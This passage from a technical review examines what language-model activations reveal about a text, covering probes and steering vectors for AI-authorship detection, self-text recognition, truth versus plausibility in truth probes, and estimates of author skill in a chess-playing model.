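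The results here also depend heavily on the choice of reader. AUROC was 0.9996 with Falcon-7B and 0.999 with OPT-2.7B, but only 0.765 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.685 with Mistral-7B. In *RepreGuard*'s tests, Mistral-7B was a better reader than Falcon-7B. A low score therefore reflects how well a method suits a reader, and is poor evidence that the reader's activations lack information about authorship.

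### Words behind the directions

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva tried to interpret their directions by passing them through the reader's final prediction step to see which tokens scored highly. On the machine side, these included "utilizing", "utilization" and "endeavors" in all four readers tested, which came from three model families. The human side was less consistent but tended towards casual words such as "anyway" and "basically".

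Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also trained a classifier on a hand-made list of style features, including dashes, formal connectives such as "Moreover", and hedges such as "kinda". It reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL and 0.76 to 0.82 on MIRAGE, a benchmark of text that models wrote, polished or rewrote. The activation-based detector scored 0.09 to 0.24 higher, which they attribute to additional signal in the hidden representations. But a hand-made list is a weak substitute for full word statistics, and much of the gap could come from small differences in the frequency of thousands of ordinary words missing from the list.

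A fine-tuned RoBERTa came close to the *SV-Detect* detector when training and test texts were of the same kind, with AUROCs of 0.983 to 1.000 against 0.998 to 1.000. The activations helped more when the kind of text changed. When trained on one DetectRL domain and tested on another, the detector scored roughly 7 to 14 points higher than RoBERTa on F1, a measure that balances missed machine texts against false alarms. Across benchmarks, it beat a larger RoBERTa when both were trained on MIRAGE and tested on DetectRL (0.943 against 0.866), but lost when the benchmarks were swapped (0.894 against 0.918).

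### Probes against word counts

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared activations with full word counts. It used three collections of German text: 300 chat messages by students, cut to 25 words, 103 segments from local newspaper articles, and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. The chat messages were never published, and the newspaper articles had apparently never been available in digital form, so the models are unlikely to have memorised either. Recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the machine versions.

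Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Apertus families, and their post-trained versions. Each prompt consisted of a text followed by the question of whether a human or an AI had written it. Laubrock trained linear probes on the activations at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, and compared the probes at two thirds of each network's depth. All versions of the same human original stayed together in either the training or the test data, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a topic.

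The study measures performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory in psychology:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 is equivalent to guessing, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a negative value means the scores rank the texts in the wrong order. Perfect separation would make d′ infinite, so Laubrock caps it. The cap depends on the number of texts and is 3.14 for the news and 3.73 for the textbook summaries.

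| d′ | Chats | News | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 1.73 | near the cap | near the cap |
| Probe on activations, median | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Answers of the base models | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −0.12 to 1.64 |
| Answers of the post-trained models | −0.81 to 0.28 | −1.01 to 0.07 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes did well, but a classifier that counted single words and pairs of words did at least as well, with an AUROC of 0.99 or more on both the news and the textbook summaries. On the chats, Laubrock trained a probe on the average of the input embeddings, the token vectors that enter the first layer. This average omits word order and context, yet the probe reached a d′ of 1.48, slightly above the median for deep activations. The collection has only 61 human messages, so a probe trained on thousands of numbers may miss some of the information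 in the activations. Even so, the network's layers did not make authorship noticeably easier to detect than the words alone did.

The signal also depended on the kind of text. When Laubrock applied it to the chats, a probe trained on the news ranked human messages as more machine-like than machine ones (median d′ of −0.46 for the Gemma models). Classifiers that used only word or character sequences from other news articles made the same mistake (−0.53 and −0.55). The reversal therefore comes from the texts, where features that mark machine writing in German news tend to mark human writing in these chats, and the activations reflect that.

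### Why the answers were worse than the probes

The models made little use of this information in their own answers. Laubrock measured how strongly each model preferred the word for "AI" over the word for "human" as its next token. Many of the resulting d′ values were near zero, and some were clearly negative. A negative value means that human texts moved the model further towards "AI" than machine texts did, which a general bias towards one answer cannot cause. It doesn't mean that the model gave mostly wrong answers, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to over 95% of the texts.

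The machine-written chats were more verbal and more varied in vocabulary than the students' messages, but most post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and low readability as signs of AI. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of formal AI prose, though the study could not test this directly. Placing 16 labelled examples before each text improved most of the models' answers, so part of the problem was a correctable mistake about which features go with which label.

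Post-training made the answers worse on average. With the same prompt, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change across the six model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). Post-training also made most models more responsive to claims about how common AI-written text was. Raising the share of AI-written texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% would raise an ideal observer's log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77 nats. The same change raised the base models' log-odds by 0.18 to 1.40 nats, and those of five of the six post-trained models by 3.67 to 10.93.

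The developers of OLMo 2 and Apertus released versions of each model from after each stage of post-training, so Laubrock could see when the answers changed. On the textbook summaries, most of the change came in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and OLMo 2 from −0.12 to −0.50, and later stages had little effect.

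To find out where in the prompt the change acts, Laubrock copied activations at chosen positions after layer 16 of 32 from each base model into the same place in its fine-tuned version, then let the fine-tuned model finish its computation. Copying the activations for the text itself had almost no effect, and Apertus stayed near zero at −0.11. Copying those for the question and the answer cue that follow the text fully restored the base models' performance, raising Apertus to 0.41 and OLMo 2 to 0.04. So by the middle of the network, fine-tuning had mainly changed how the later positions used the text.

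In earlier layers, the text's activations carried part of the change in Apertus but none in OLMo 2. Laubrock also built hybrids from the lower layers of one version, base or fine-tuned, and the upper layers of the other. The first eight fine-tuned layers were enough to remove Apertus's ability to discriminate, even with base layers above them. But some hybrids did better or worse than both of the versions they combined, so these results show only roughly where the responsible weights are.

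### Negated statements

Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on judgements of whether statements were true. Since the German texts could not be shared, Laubrock repeated the analysis with public sets of true and false statements, including negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every base model, the probes separated true from false negated statements at the maximum measurable d′ of 4.54. But the answers from the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus had d′ values of only 0.80 and −0.88, which supervised fine-tuning raised to 3.36 and 4.54.

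In the two base models, a probe trained on simple, affirmative statements ranked the negated statements in the wrong order, as if it detected whether the city and country belonged together but ignored the "not". This is a clue to the original mistake. After fine-tuning, the probe ranked them correctly. In OLMo 2, the improvement began in the statement itself, and inserting the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement alone at layer 12 gave the base model 82% of it. In Apertus, the same insertion gave at most 23%, and most of the improvement first appeared at the positions after the statement.

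Activations add something to word counts here because the probe must rely on the model's knowledge of geography, as with the sentence about Sydney. Identifying authorship in Laubrock's collections required no such knowledge, because the distinguishing features were already visible in word choice.

The training data may explain the opposite effects. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, among 939,344 conversations. Laubrock's search found no request to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. A search for set phrases can miss some, so the study also tested the idea by experiment.

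### Training a model to judge authorship

Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in one condition added 1,994 correctly labelled judgements about the authorship of German news. Other conditions used random labels, labels based on how formal a text was, or an unrelated question about the same texts.

| d′ of the answers | Conversations only | With correct news labels | With random news labels |
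|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen news of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on the correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on both news collections and the textbook summaries, but made them worse than guessing on the chats. A probe trained on the chats could still separate them by authorship in the same fine-tuned model, with a d′ of 1.32. The model had learned to answer from features that distinguish human from machine news, and those features are misleading in chats.

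Laubrock checked this explanation message by message. A probe fitted on news in the original base model predicted the fine-tuned model's answers to the chats with a rank correlation of 0.68. A classifier using word sequences from the same news had a correlation of only 0.32. The probe's correlation was still 0.63 after controlling for the word classifier, while the word classifier added almost nothing after controlling for the probe. This is the study's best evidence that activations organise style in a way that simple word counts don't capture. But the extra structure did not make the judgements more accurate, since both the probe and the word classifier ranked the chats in the wrong order.

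The experiment shows that training labels can set the direction of such judgements. It did not reproduce the decline caused by OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, so it does not identify what went wrong in the original model.

### Recognising its own text

Laubrock's pilot work gives little support for the idea that a model recognises its own writing better than machine text in general. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the machine chats and were asked whether a human or an AI had written each message. GPT-5.4 attributed at most 7% of its own messages to an AI, and Opus at most 14%. Their confidence ratings were more informative, ranking machine messages above human ones with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.73 for GPT-5.4 and 0.69 to 0.90 for Opus, depending on the prompt.

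In an older experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) asked a much smaller model directly whether it had written a text (*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*). The texts were summaries and continuations of articles, shown with the original instructions. When the model had to choose its own text from a pair, it could at first tell its writing from human writing and, on most datasets, from other models' writing. Much of this ability came from length, because its texts tended to be longer. After the researchers cut all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own texts from human ones, but it largely lost the ability to tell them from other models' texts.

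The task was harder when the model saw only one text at a time. It gave a higher probability of "Yes" to its own text than to the human one in 52% to 66% of pairs, depending on the dataset, where guessing would give 50%. The corresponding base model did so in 48% to 50%. The post-trained model did not seem to rely on perplexity. It assigned lower perplexity to its own texts than to human texts in all four datasets, but the difference had almost no correlation with its answers. In most comparisons, it would have done better by choosing the text with lower perplexity.

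Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the activations behind these answers. They took 290 pairs in which the model had judged both texts correctly, and subtracted its average activations for human texts from those for its own. They also removed components associated with simply answering "A", "Yes" or "I". Adding the remaining vector to the activations around layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim to have written every text, including the human ones, and subtracting it could make the model deny having written any. Adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so the vector was not just making the model more likely to agree.

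To test whether the model normally uses this direction, researchers removed it from the activations at layer 16. The share of texts the model claimed to have written fell from about 50% to under 30%. In another test, they added it only at the tokens of the text, not at the position where the model answers. This also changed the model's judgement, even though the words were the same.

These interventions show that the vector affects claims of authorship, but not that it represents authorship accurately. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational at one end and unpleasant or highly technical at the other, which suggests that it represents a simpler property. The base model's activations also moved further along the vector for the assistant's text than for human text, although the base model could not identify its own writing. Post-training therefore seems to have connected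 an existing distinction of style to the answer "I wrote this". This is compatible with Laubrock's finding that post-training usually harmed judgements about AI authorship, because an assistant may learn what its own answers look like without learning what machine-written chats look like.

### Author or style?

On balance, these activations seem to reflect a text's style rather than knowledge of its author. If a detector's direction represented machine authorship itself, it should also work on models that write differently. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva tested this on RAID, which includes text from base models, which have not been trained as assistants. With a threshold that flagged 5% of human texts, a detector trained on DetectRL caught 65% of the assistants' texts but only 27% of the base models'. A version trained on text polished by GPT-3.5 caught 71% of the assistants' texts and 10% of the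 base models'. After training on RAID itself, the same method caught 99.7% of both. So the activations did contain signs that distinguished base-model text from human text, but these differed from the signs of an assistant's text.

Changing the style of machine text while leaving a machine as its author had a similar effect. Liang and Li's detector, set to flag 1% of human texts, caught 97% of the machine texts before polishing and 24% after. Neither experiment rules out a weaker signal tied to an individual author. Finding one would require comparing several authors writing in the same style. In the closest available test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct could barely distinguish its own text from other assistants' once the lengths matched.

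## Do activations separate true statements from merely likely ones?

Truth is a better test than authorship of what activations reveal beyond the words themselves, because word counts can't show whether a city is in France. Researchers usually train truth probes on statements the model did not write, so the results are direct evidence about reading.

Many of these statements come from templates that researchers fill in from a database. No author's beliefs lie behind them, so experiments that use them can't show whether activations track an author's knowledge. They can only help show whether activations track the model's own knowledge or how plausible a statement is.

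### Building a truth probe

The usual starting point is the work of Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, on Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect simple statements with labels, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" (false).
2. Run the model over each statement and record the activations at the final full stop, from one layer in the early or middle part of the network.
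3. Fit a linear probe that separates the vectors of true statements from those of false ones.
4. Test the probe on statements about a different topic.

The full stop is a natural choice because its activations can draw on the whole sentence. To check that this position matters, Marks and Tegmark asked a model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The answer moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or at the position where the model answers.

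For the third step, many researchers use logistic regression. The alternative, as with authorship, is a difference of means, which takes the average vector for true statements minus the average for false ones as the "truth direction". Unlike the difference of means, logistic regression can tilt its direction to cancel out another feature that overlaps with truth. It may then separate the training statements well without pointing along the direction the model uses.

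The probes transferred surprisingly well to new topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", scored over 95% on statements about what Spanish words mean. The two topics share almost no content, so the probes must have used a fairly general property, though not necessarily truth.

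### Truth against likelihood

A probe that seems to detect truth may only be detecting how likely the text is. Across the statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that the largest model gave the text, and across those about Spanish words the correlation was 0.95. A probe that measured only likelihood would therefore do very well on both.

This link does not hold for negated sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model rates "France" as the most probable country, although that word makes the sentence false. The table shows how two ideal detectors, one of truth and one of how likely the last word is, would classify four such sentences.

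| | Likely last word | Unlikely last word |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Paris is in France." Both detectors: true | "Paris is not in Japan." Truth detector: true. Likelihood detector: false |
| False | "Paris is not in France." Truth detector: false. Likelihood detector: true | "Paris is in Japan." Both detectors: false |

A truth detector and a likelihood detector give different results only on the top-right and bottom-left cells. On a test set made up of the other two cells, both would have an AUROC of 1. With equal numbers of statements in all four cells, the likelihood detector's AUROC would fall to 0.5, and with only the top-right and bottom-left cells it would fall to 0.

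In Marks and Tegmark's sets of negated statements, true statements tended to be less likely than false ones. The correlation between truth and log-probability was −0.63 for statements about cities and −0.89 for statements about Spanish words. They also trained probes on likelihood alone, using 10,000 texts that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes separated true from false affirmative statements about Spanish words, but did worse than chance on sets where truth and likelihood were negatively correlated. Activations therefore contain information relevant to truth beyond the likelihood of the wording.

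How well activations separate true statements from merely likely ones depends on the model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the direction for "smaller than" statements, which suggests the main feature may be something other than truth. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statements shared the same direction.

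However, an unlikely sentence can still make a plausible claim, as "Paris is not in Japan" does. A probe that detected whether people generally accept a claim would classify all four cells correctly. Marks and Tegmark concede that with simple, uncontroversial statements, they can't tell whether a probe detects truth or what is "commonly believed".

### Pushing activations along the truth direction

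Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the truth direction in its own judgements. They showed the model a Spanish word with a wrong translation, added the truth direction at the end of the statement, and measured whether the model now labelled it "TRUE". The score is the share of the normal gap between false and true statements that the push closes:

effect = (D_pushed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

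D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". In an invented example, D is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, a gap of 1.6. If adding the direction raises D for false statements to 0.56, it closes 1.36 of that gap, so the effect is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. For true statements, the researchers subtracted the direction and measured how far D fell.

| Source and type of direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
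|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first row shows that a direction learned from cities can change the model's judgement of Spanish vocabulary. But the last row shows that a direction learned from likelihood alone also closed about 70% of the gap for false statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood are closely correlated for these Spanish statements. If so, almost all the statements tested fall in the two cells where the explanations agree. The test shows that the model uses some information along these directions, but it is weak evidence that this information is about truth. Repeating the intervention on negated statements would be more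 informative.

### Impossible and merely unlikely events

Likelihood is an imperfect measure of plausibility, so a truth probe that outperforms it could only be measuring plausibility better. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compares pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order. Some pairs contrast a possible event with an impossible one ("The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher"). Others contrast a likely event with an unlikely one ("The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny").

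Five language models gave the more plausible sentence a higher likelihood in 93% to 98% of the first kind of pair, but in only 74% to 84% of the second. Average human ratings favoured the more plausible sentence in 100% and 95% of pairs, respectively. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters, still did worse than people. Likelihood also depended on surface features such as word choice, while the models' activations were partly organised by plausibility itself. A probe could therefore outperform likelihood by detecting plausibility in the activations rather than truth.

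This matters for truth datasets because their false statements are often far-fetched. The claim that Denver is in Vietnam, for example, is probably closer to the laptop buying the teacher than to the boy tutoring the nanny. Servedio et al. (2025) object that earlier studies often relied on unrealistic synthetic data, and built a harder dataset from plausible true and false statements.

### Earlier sentences change the score

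A probe's score for a statement such as "Paris is in France" may depend on the sentence before it, even though the statement's truth does not. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with school science questions. One question asked when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The prompt then stated that a premise, "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", was correct or incorrect, and finally proposed an answer. The researchers trained probes without any premises, then measured how adding premises affected the probes' scores.

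With one such probe on Llama 2 7B, right answers scored 0.78 on average after premises that the prompt called correct, but 0.59 when the prompt called the same premises incorrect. The average for wrong answers rose from 0.24 to 0.41. A false assertion about the premises was therefore enough to change the answers' truth scores, even though the facts were the same.

Some of this is reasonable, since a premise can bear on an answer. But replacing the premises with random characters changed this probe's scores about as much, on average, as the real premises did. Training on prompts with premises roughly halved that error. In the later layers of another model, OLMo 7B, post-training made the scores depend more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. The post-trained version seemed more likely to treat earlier assertions as true.

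The direction also seems to have some effect on the model's reasoning. When Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in Llama 2 13B, the scores of answers that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the scores of answers that contradicted them rose.

Some false contexts matter less. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put five worked examples, three of them wrong, before multiple-choice questions. The truth probes performed almost as well as they did with five correct examples. The two findings are compatible because the worked examples were about other questions, so they gave no evidence about the final answer. An equal drop in every score would also have left the AUROC unchanged.

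In conversation, a truth probe's score may follow the model's commitment to an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) applied a fixed truth probe to dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B and found that the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept. Probes can also detect the opinion of a character in the text.

### Statements the model never learned

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise a different objection, about the labels. The statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, as anyone with a map can check. But a model that never encountered Bissau has no basis for calling it false, and training a probe to do so may teach it about the researchers' labels and not the model's knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore define three classes relative to what a model has learned, K:

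- true, if P(statement | K) reaches a threshold
- false, if P(negation | K) reaches a threshold
- neither, if both probabilities fall short

Suppose a model knows whether 80 out of 100 statements are true, and half of the other 20 are true. A probe that read the model's knowledge perfectly would classify the 80 correctly and get about 10 of the other 20 right by chance, for an accuracy of about 90%. A probe that reliably scored 98% on such a set would be using something besides that knowledge.

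Researchers rarely know which facts are missing from a model's training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore wrote statements about invented cities, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary two-class probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even when an added procedure allowed them to abstain.

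Their probe has three parts, for true, false and neither, and looks for the signal at every token instead of only the last. It classified statements better and transferred better to new topics. The directions it found for true and false were not opposites. They scored 1.93 on one measure of the number of independent directions, where a single axis would score 1. In a causal test, this probe had the largest effect on the probability of correct words relative to random ones, and the difference of means had the smallest.

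The results show that a high score from a two-class probe does not prove that the model has learned the fact, but they are less conclusive about what the third signal represents. "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string as well as an unknown city, so a probe could detect "neither" from the odd name. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that using invented names to stand in for missing knowledge needs further validation. Real but obscure places with ordinary-looking names would be a harder test.

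### Uneven transfer

A probe that detects truth in general should work on any kind of factual question. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, barely above guessing. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy in both cases.

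Training a probe on more than 40 datasets raised its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the amount of data, and about ten examples per dataset were enough. Liu and colleagues take this as support for a shared direction for truth. But for many tasks that had only a correct answer, they used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to write a convincing false one. A probe could therefore gain some accuracy by separating reference answers from GPT's rather than true from false, and earlier results on authorship suggest this is easy in longer texts.

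Bao and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the models themselves. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. In Llama 2 7B, the probes did no better than chance on any topic. In Llama 3.1 8B they beat chance on four, and in the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B on all six. Probes can beat chance and still be inaccurate, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights as a control, AUROCs on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes needed something the model had learned. The control doesn't show whether the probes detected truth or plausibility, because a model learns both in training.

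Probes trained on simple statements also transferred to a model's answers to questions. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each trivia question from Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that a probe scored as true. Before filtering, 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe kept 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. This means it removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, which is useful but leaves most of the errors in place.

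### Do activations contain more than the answer?

Activations that track truth may still reveal no more than the model's answers do, though some researchers believe they reveal more. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on activations to estimate economic statistics, using a few dozen labelled examples. These estimates were often more accurate than the figures the model gave in text, especially for less common statistics. The result held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model.

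Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues answered "mostly not" in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (October 2026). They tested 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters on three knowledge benchmarks, for 36 combinations. For each combination, they averaged the difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions, and used the resulting direction to choose among the options. They compared this with two ways of reading the model's output. Cloze scoring uses the probability of an answer's wording after the question, while the lettered method shows the model all the options and uses the probabilities of their letters.

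The direction beat cloze scoring in 34 of the 36 combinations but lost to the best lettered method in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. With 200 labelled questions instead of 50, it still trailed by 8.2 to 12.8 points. The comparison with lettered methods suggests that cloze scoring was a poor way to get the model's answer. A researcher who compared the direction only with cloze scoring would conclude that the model had hidden knowledge.

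TruthfulQA was the exception. The direction was more accurate than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, but had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B. A direction that used the answers without their questions achieved 96% of that accuracy, so relating each answer to its question added little. This answer-only direction also transferred to ordinary true and false statements, so wording specific to TruthfulQA can't fully explain the result. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that most of the advantage comes from a truth component of the answer text, which the outputs of larger models come to match. The TruthfulQA directions were also nearly at right angles to those from the knowledge benchmarks, which were similar to one another. This may be why Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe transferred so badly.

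Other work from 2026 also finds small gains over good baselines, mostly for a model's own answers:

- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already used the model's output. The AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions and by less than 0.005 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a database. In the second task, there was almost no room for improvement.
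- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared activations with features of the prompt, including the question's category. Activations improved the prediction of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the noise.
- *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) predicted which questions a model would get wrong. A probe had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72, while the probability the model gave to its own answer being correct reached 0.72 to 0.84. The average failure rate of five other models on the same question did best, at 0.86 to 0.93.

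The last result suggests that much of what predicts an error is the difficulty of the question, which can be judged without access to the model. However, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a probe on activations was far better calibrated than the model's stated confidence on factual questions. But the probe missed wrong answers that the model gave consistently, and it was about as good as a majority vote at choosing among answers. It may therefore have measured how strongly the model favored an answer rather than whether the answer was true.

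*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) controlled for plausibility unusually well. Its test texts described an ant moving north, south, east or west on a grid, then stated the ant's final position. Every false position was the true endpoint of some other path, so a detector given only the position scored exactly 0.500, no better than chance. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's output scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to track silently, they scored 0.58 and 0.54. The activations thus contained the result of a calculation that the output only partly revealed, but the probe's advantage mostly disappeared when the calculation was too hard.

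In the same work, a baseline using ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes on free-form answers. Rough rules for labelling these answers as correct could also create a false signal.

### Which results require the reader's knowledge

The ant experiment is the clearest evidence that activations separate true statements from merely likely ones. No general belief exists about where the ant ended up, and the false positions were as ordinary as the true ones, so the probe could score above chance on new paths only by using something the model had computed from the text. Negated statements are the next best evidence. A detector of likely wording would label the true ones false and the false ones true, but a detector of generally accepted claims would label them correctly. Results on these statements therefore show knowledge of geography or Spanish, but not that the model separates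 fact from consensus.

Plausibility could explain all of a probe's high scores on tests that use only affirmative statements, and much of the causal effect on Spanish vocabulary. To separate truth from common belief, researchers would need popular falsehoods and little-known truths, matched for wording and limited to facts the model has learned. TruthfulQA comes closest, but its answers are not matched in this way, and a probe can judge most of them without seeing the question.

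Armstrong and colleagues' negative result is not evidence that the model reading the text lacks knowledge. A model that knows the capital of Australia can both represent it in its activations and answer correctly when asked, so a probe would add nothing.

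## Do activations represent what the author believes or how skilled the author is?

Most truth probes learn from template sentences that no author believed. In ordinary text, an author's beliefs and abilities affect what comes next, so estimating them helps a model predict the text. Experiments with chess games, essays and fictional characters suggest that models often make such estimates when the text contains clues. But these estimates can be wrong, and they can't include knowledge that didn't affect the text.

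### Why prediction rewards guessing the author

If several kinds of author could have written a text, the best prediction of what comes next is an average over them, weighted by how common each kind is and how well it explains the text so far:

p(next | text) = Σₐ p(a | text) · p(next | text, a)

p(a | text) = p(a) · p(text | a) / Σ_b p(b) · p(text | b)

Here a is a kind of author, p(a) is how common that kind is, and p(text | a) is the probability that such an author would write the text. The sum over b covers all kinds of author.

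Suppose half of all authors are experts, who get 2% of their statements wrong, and half are novices, who get 40% wrong. A text contains two correct statements followed by an error. An expert would produce that sequence with probability 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.019, and a novice with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.144. The probability that the author is a novice is therefore 0.144/0.163, or about 0.88. The next statement is wrong with probability 0.882 × 0.4 + 0.118 × 0.02, or about 0.36.

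| Statements so far | Author is a novice | Next statement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Correct | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Correct, correct | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Correct, correct, wrong | 0.88 | 0.36 |

A model that ignored the author would always give the next statement a 0.21 probability of being wrong. After the sequence in the last row, its average surprisal at whether that statement is right or wrong would be 0.71 nats, compared with 0.65 for a model that updated its estimate. Training rewards lower surprisal, so it favours the second model.

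The calculation works only if the model can identify which statements are wrong, so an estimate of the author's knowledge depends on the model's own knowledge. The estimate also describes authors with this record as a group, so the model will underestimate the roughly 12% who are experts but made a mistake.

The formula doesn't show that a network must store its estimate of the author in a form that a probe can find. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested whether one does, using a toy encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of propositions, the second believed another, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no information about who wrote them. Halfway through an article, a linear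 probe on the network's activations identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for the first kind of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that author's beliefs.

In this example, the propositions largely reveal the author, so counting them might work about as well as the probe. The second result is more informative because it shows that the network's estimate of the author affects what the network writes.

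### A chess model that estimates its players

Chess is useful for studying estimates of skill because players have numerical ratings and anyone can check the quality of a move. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on the records of 16 million Lichess games. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million parameters. They learned only to predict the next character of records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and were not given the rules. The larger model still made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe could read the contents of each square from its activations with 99.6% accuracy.

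Karvonen then trained a probe to estimate the rating of the player with the white pieces, using activations from turns 25 to 35. Its average error was 150 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. However, most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, and a probe on a network with random weights had an average error of only 215. Karvonen therefore switched to a test that was easier to interpret, distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. On the larger model the probe was 90.5% accurate, compared with 69.3% on a network with random weights.

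The random network has learned nothing about chess, but its activations still preserve much of the game record. A probe trained on labelled games can therefore learn, for example, that strong players use some sequences of moves more often. If the two groups were equal in size, guessing would give 50%, so about 19 of the 40 points above guessing didn't depend on training the model, and the other 21 did. A classifier trained directly on counts of moves might do better than the random network, which would further reduce the gain attributable to the model. Strong players' moves may also be more predictable than weak players' moves, so the probe's accuracy alone doesn't rule out that it is detecting how plausible the moves are rather than how skilled the player is.

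To test whether the model uses its estimate, Karvonen subtracted the average activations in 2,000 low-skill games from those in 2,000 high-skill games. Karvonen then added this "skill vector" to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model played the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level. Some games began from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the percentage of games the model won, counting a draw as half a win.

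| Start of game and model | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 16 layers | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| Normal, 8 layers | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 20 random moves, 16 layers | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 20 random moves, 8 layers | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

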